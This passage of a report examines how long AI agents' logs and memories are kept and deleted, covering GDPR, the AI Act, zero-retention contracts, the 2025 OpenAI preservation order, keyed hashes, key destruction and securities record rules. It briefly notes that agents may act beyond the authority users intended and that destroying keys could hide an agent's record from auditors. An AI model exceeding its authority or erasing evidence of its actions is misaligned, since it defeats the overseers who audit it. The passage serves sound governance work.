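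The deployer could instead let a memory last only as long as its source. Before deleting the January log in July, the harness would list every memory that depends on it. The agent could then drop each memory or confirm it again. To confirm a supplier's bank details, the agent would contact the supplier, and the reply would become the new source. This is more work, but it limits both the age of the evidence and the age of the facts an agent acts on. It suits bank details better than thousands of minor preferences, which the deployer might reasonably keep after deleting their sources.

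Either version depends on the provenance links discussed earlier. Without them, the deployer can't tell which parts of an old log still matter.

### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the main duties to limit and delete personal data. Its data minimisation principle limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under its storage limitation principle, the organisation may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond.

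Auditing is a legitimate purpose, but the chance that someone may want a record one day is a weak reason to keep a full transcript for ten years. The operator would need to explain which records it keeps, for what kind of investigation, and why a shorter period wouldn't be enough. ISO/IEC's draft is consistent with this, as it requires technical documentation to justify privacy constraints and include retention policies.

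datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, describes the AI Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. What happens when a person asks for erasure within those six months is less clear, because each law gives way to the other. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where EU law requires an organisation to keep the data. The AI Act's minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. A sensible reading is that the operator must keep a usable log for six months but has to minimise the personal data in it from the start. Courts may read it differently, and until December 2027 operators can't rely on the Act's minimum at all.

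Erasure also has to cover data outside the log. If a supplier's employee asks the firm to erase an email, the firm needs to find the memories, summaries and merged entries that came from it. A privacy officer can do this by following the same provenance links as an auditor, but forwards from the source, which will be difficult if the firm's provenance records are poor.

Continuous recording also captures people who never chose to deal with the system. A microphone in a meeting room picks up visitors, and a camera on a pair of glasses films other passengers on a bus. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but the exemption is narrow. In 2014, in a case brought by František Ryneš, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the public street.

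European data protection authorities expect operators to delete most surveillance video within a few days. Their 2019 guidelines call for more justification the longer the storage lasts, especially beyond 72 hours. An operator of a high-risk system with a camera could try to meet both this expectation and the six-month retention period for logs by keeping the event log for six months and the raw footage for three days, except for the frames that led to an action. An auditor would then be unable to check the deleted footage for things the system overlooked.

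Bystanders also have trouble using their rights. A visitor may not know that a recording exists. If she does ask for erasure, the operator may have to run voice recognition on everyone in the archive to find her voice, which would intrude on more people than the original recording did. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to collect extra information just to identify someone who makes a request. Deleting recordings early therefore often protects bystanders better than a right to request erasure.

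### When the provider keeps nothing

Some business customers have contracts that limit what the provider retains. OpenAI offers approved customers of its developer platform "zero data retention", which excludes their content from the abuse-monitoring logs that it otherwise keeps for up to 30 days. The customer can still keep everything on its own systems, and if it stores the assembled context of every call, an auditor loses little of the text.

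The auditor loses a second copy of the calls to compare with the customer's log. If the customer's logging fails for an afternoon, nobody has the text of that afternoon's calls.

OpenAI can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, as it does with compaction summaries, without storing a copy. The customer then has the only copy, but only OpenAI can decrypt it. To read it, an auditor would need both companies to cooperate and OpenAI to still have the right key.

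Zero-retention contracts can be compatible with the AI Act because providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. A company that buys a model under such a contract and builds a high-risk agent on it will usually control the harness and therefore the logs. When a vendor runs the agent for a customer, the logs may go unkept because each might assume that the other is keeping them, so their contract should specify which party is responsible.

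### When a court orders everything kept

A conflict between keeping and deleting records reached a US court in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

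The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most use of the developer platform, but not ChatGPT's Enterprise and Education customers or developers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The general duty ended on 26 September, after 136 days, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI could resume deleting new chats on its usual schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order, as well as later data from accounts that the publishers identified. A conversation that a user deleted in June could therefore still exist in October.

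In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Preserving everything had kept all the conversations available while the two sides argued about what was relevant, but it reduced the privacy of a very large number of people.

The case concerned chat logs, but a similar order could cover an agent's memory. Suppose a user tells an agent to forget a medical condition while such an order is in force. If the operator simply disabled deletion, the agent would go on using the memory. The operator would do better to move the memory to a separate store that the agent can't read, and to log the time of the move. This would satisfy the court and stop the agent from using the memory, as the user asked. An auditor could also see from the log exactly when the memory stopped influencing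 actions.

Anyone who promises users that their data will be permanently deleted should therefore mention that a court can suspend deletion. For the zero-retention customers, however, there was nothing to preserve, which means that evidence an auditor needs may be unavailable even to a court.

### Hiding content without losing the log

Engineers have several ways to reduce the personal data in a log while keeping some of its value as evidence. All of them leave the auditor with less than the full text.

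An ordinary digest offers weak protection for short pieces of data. A UK bank account number has eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and a computer that tries ten million a second will find the one behind a digest within ten seconds. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key $k$:

$$h = \text{hash}(k, x)$$

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, such as those of rules, pieces of content and server caches. Without the key, no one can work out an identifier by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the log. If the operator uses the same key throughout, an auditor can see that two entries refer to the same thing, and someone with the key can check whether a suspected account number is the one in the log.

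But an auditor can use a keyed hash only to check a value they already suspect, so it can't reveal an unknown fraudster's account number. It also matches only exact values, so "12344471" and "1234 4471" produce unrelated results unless the harness puts them into a standard form first. Shah and Kathrotia say keyed hashes cannot replace screenshots, and suggest blacking out personal details in screenshots before storage. Keyed hashes generally remain personal data under the GDPR, because someone with the key can still link entries to a person.

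For text that a reviewer has to read, such as a user's rule that compaction dropped, Shah and Kathrotia propose a separate store with encryption or strict access controls. The main log holds only a digest of the text and a pointer to it. Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its hash chain, but if the chain covers the digest rather than the text, the operator can delete the text and leave the chain intact. The digest should be keyed, because a plain digest of a short message would let someone guess the message after its deletion.

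When a text is missing, an auditor cannot tell from its absence alone whether the operator deleted it under a privacy policy or to hide a mistake. The operator should log each deletion as an event, with the time, the person or rule responsible, and the reason. An auditor could then see a burst of deletions the day after a complaint, even if the contents were gone.

Deleting every copy of a text is difficult when backups exist. Some operators encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be deleted, which makes every copy unreadable at once. The log still shows when each event happened and which component was responsible.

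Once an encryption key is destroyed, nobody can read the records it protected, including an auditor. Destroying a key is also much quicker than deleting an archive, so someone could hide a year of an agent's work by deleting a few dozen bytes. The operator could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each destruction, or by having an outside party hold part of the key. An auditor also can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the key, so a person who asked for erasure has to trust the operator that no copy exists.

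An email between two people about a third contains personal data about all three. If the operator encrypts it with the sender's key, destroying that key to meet the sender's erasure request also destroys the evidence for the other two. A separate key for each message avoids this, but the operator then needs an index of the people each message concerns, which is itself personal data. None of these methods changes a memory that the agent has already written from the message. If that memory contains an account number in plain text, destroying the email's key removes the evidence of where the number came from, but the agent can still use the number.

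### Longer-standing rules for securities firms

US securities firms have been subject to detailed retention rules for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers and dealers to keep many trading and accounting records for six years and business communications for three. In both cases, the records must be easy to access for the first two years.

Some of these periods start when a firm stops relying on the information. Brokers must keep certain details about a customer's account for six years after the account closes or the firm replaces the details, whichever comes first. An agent's memory needs a very similar rule. Under such a rule, the supplier's old account number would have been kept for six years after the payment assistant's merge on day 41.

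The rule once required firms to store electronic records on media that nobody could overwrite. Since 2023 it has also let them use an ordinary system, provided the system keeps a time-stamped audit trail that covers every change and deletion and allows the original record to be recreated. A memory store built to that standard could still merge and delete entries, because an auditor could recover the earlier versions.

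It is less clear which parts of an AI agent's operation these rules cover. An email an agent sends to a client is clearly a business communication. A note the agent writes for its own later use might count as an internal communication, a working draft or neither, because the categories date from when only people wrote notes. A cautious firm would keep any note that influenced a trade or a recommendation.

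In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, warns that AI agents may act beyond the authority a user intended and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI more generally, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. The report creates no new legal duties. These records would leave out much of what the payment assistant's auditor needed, including the merge on day 41.
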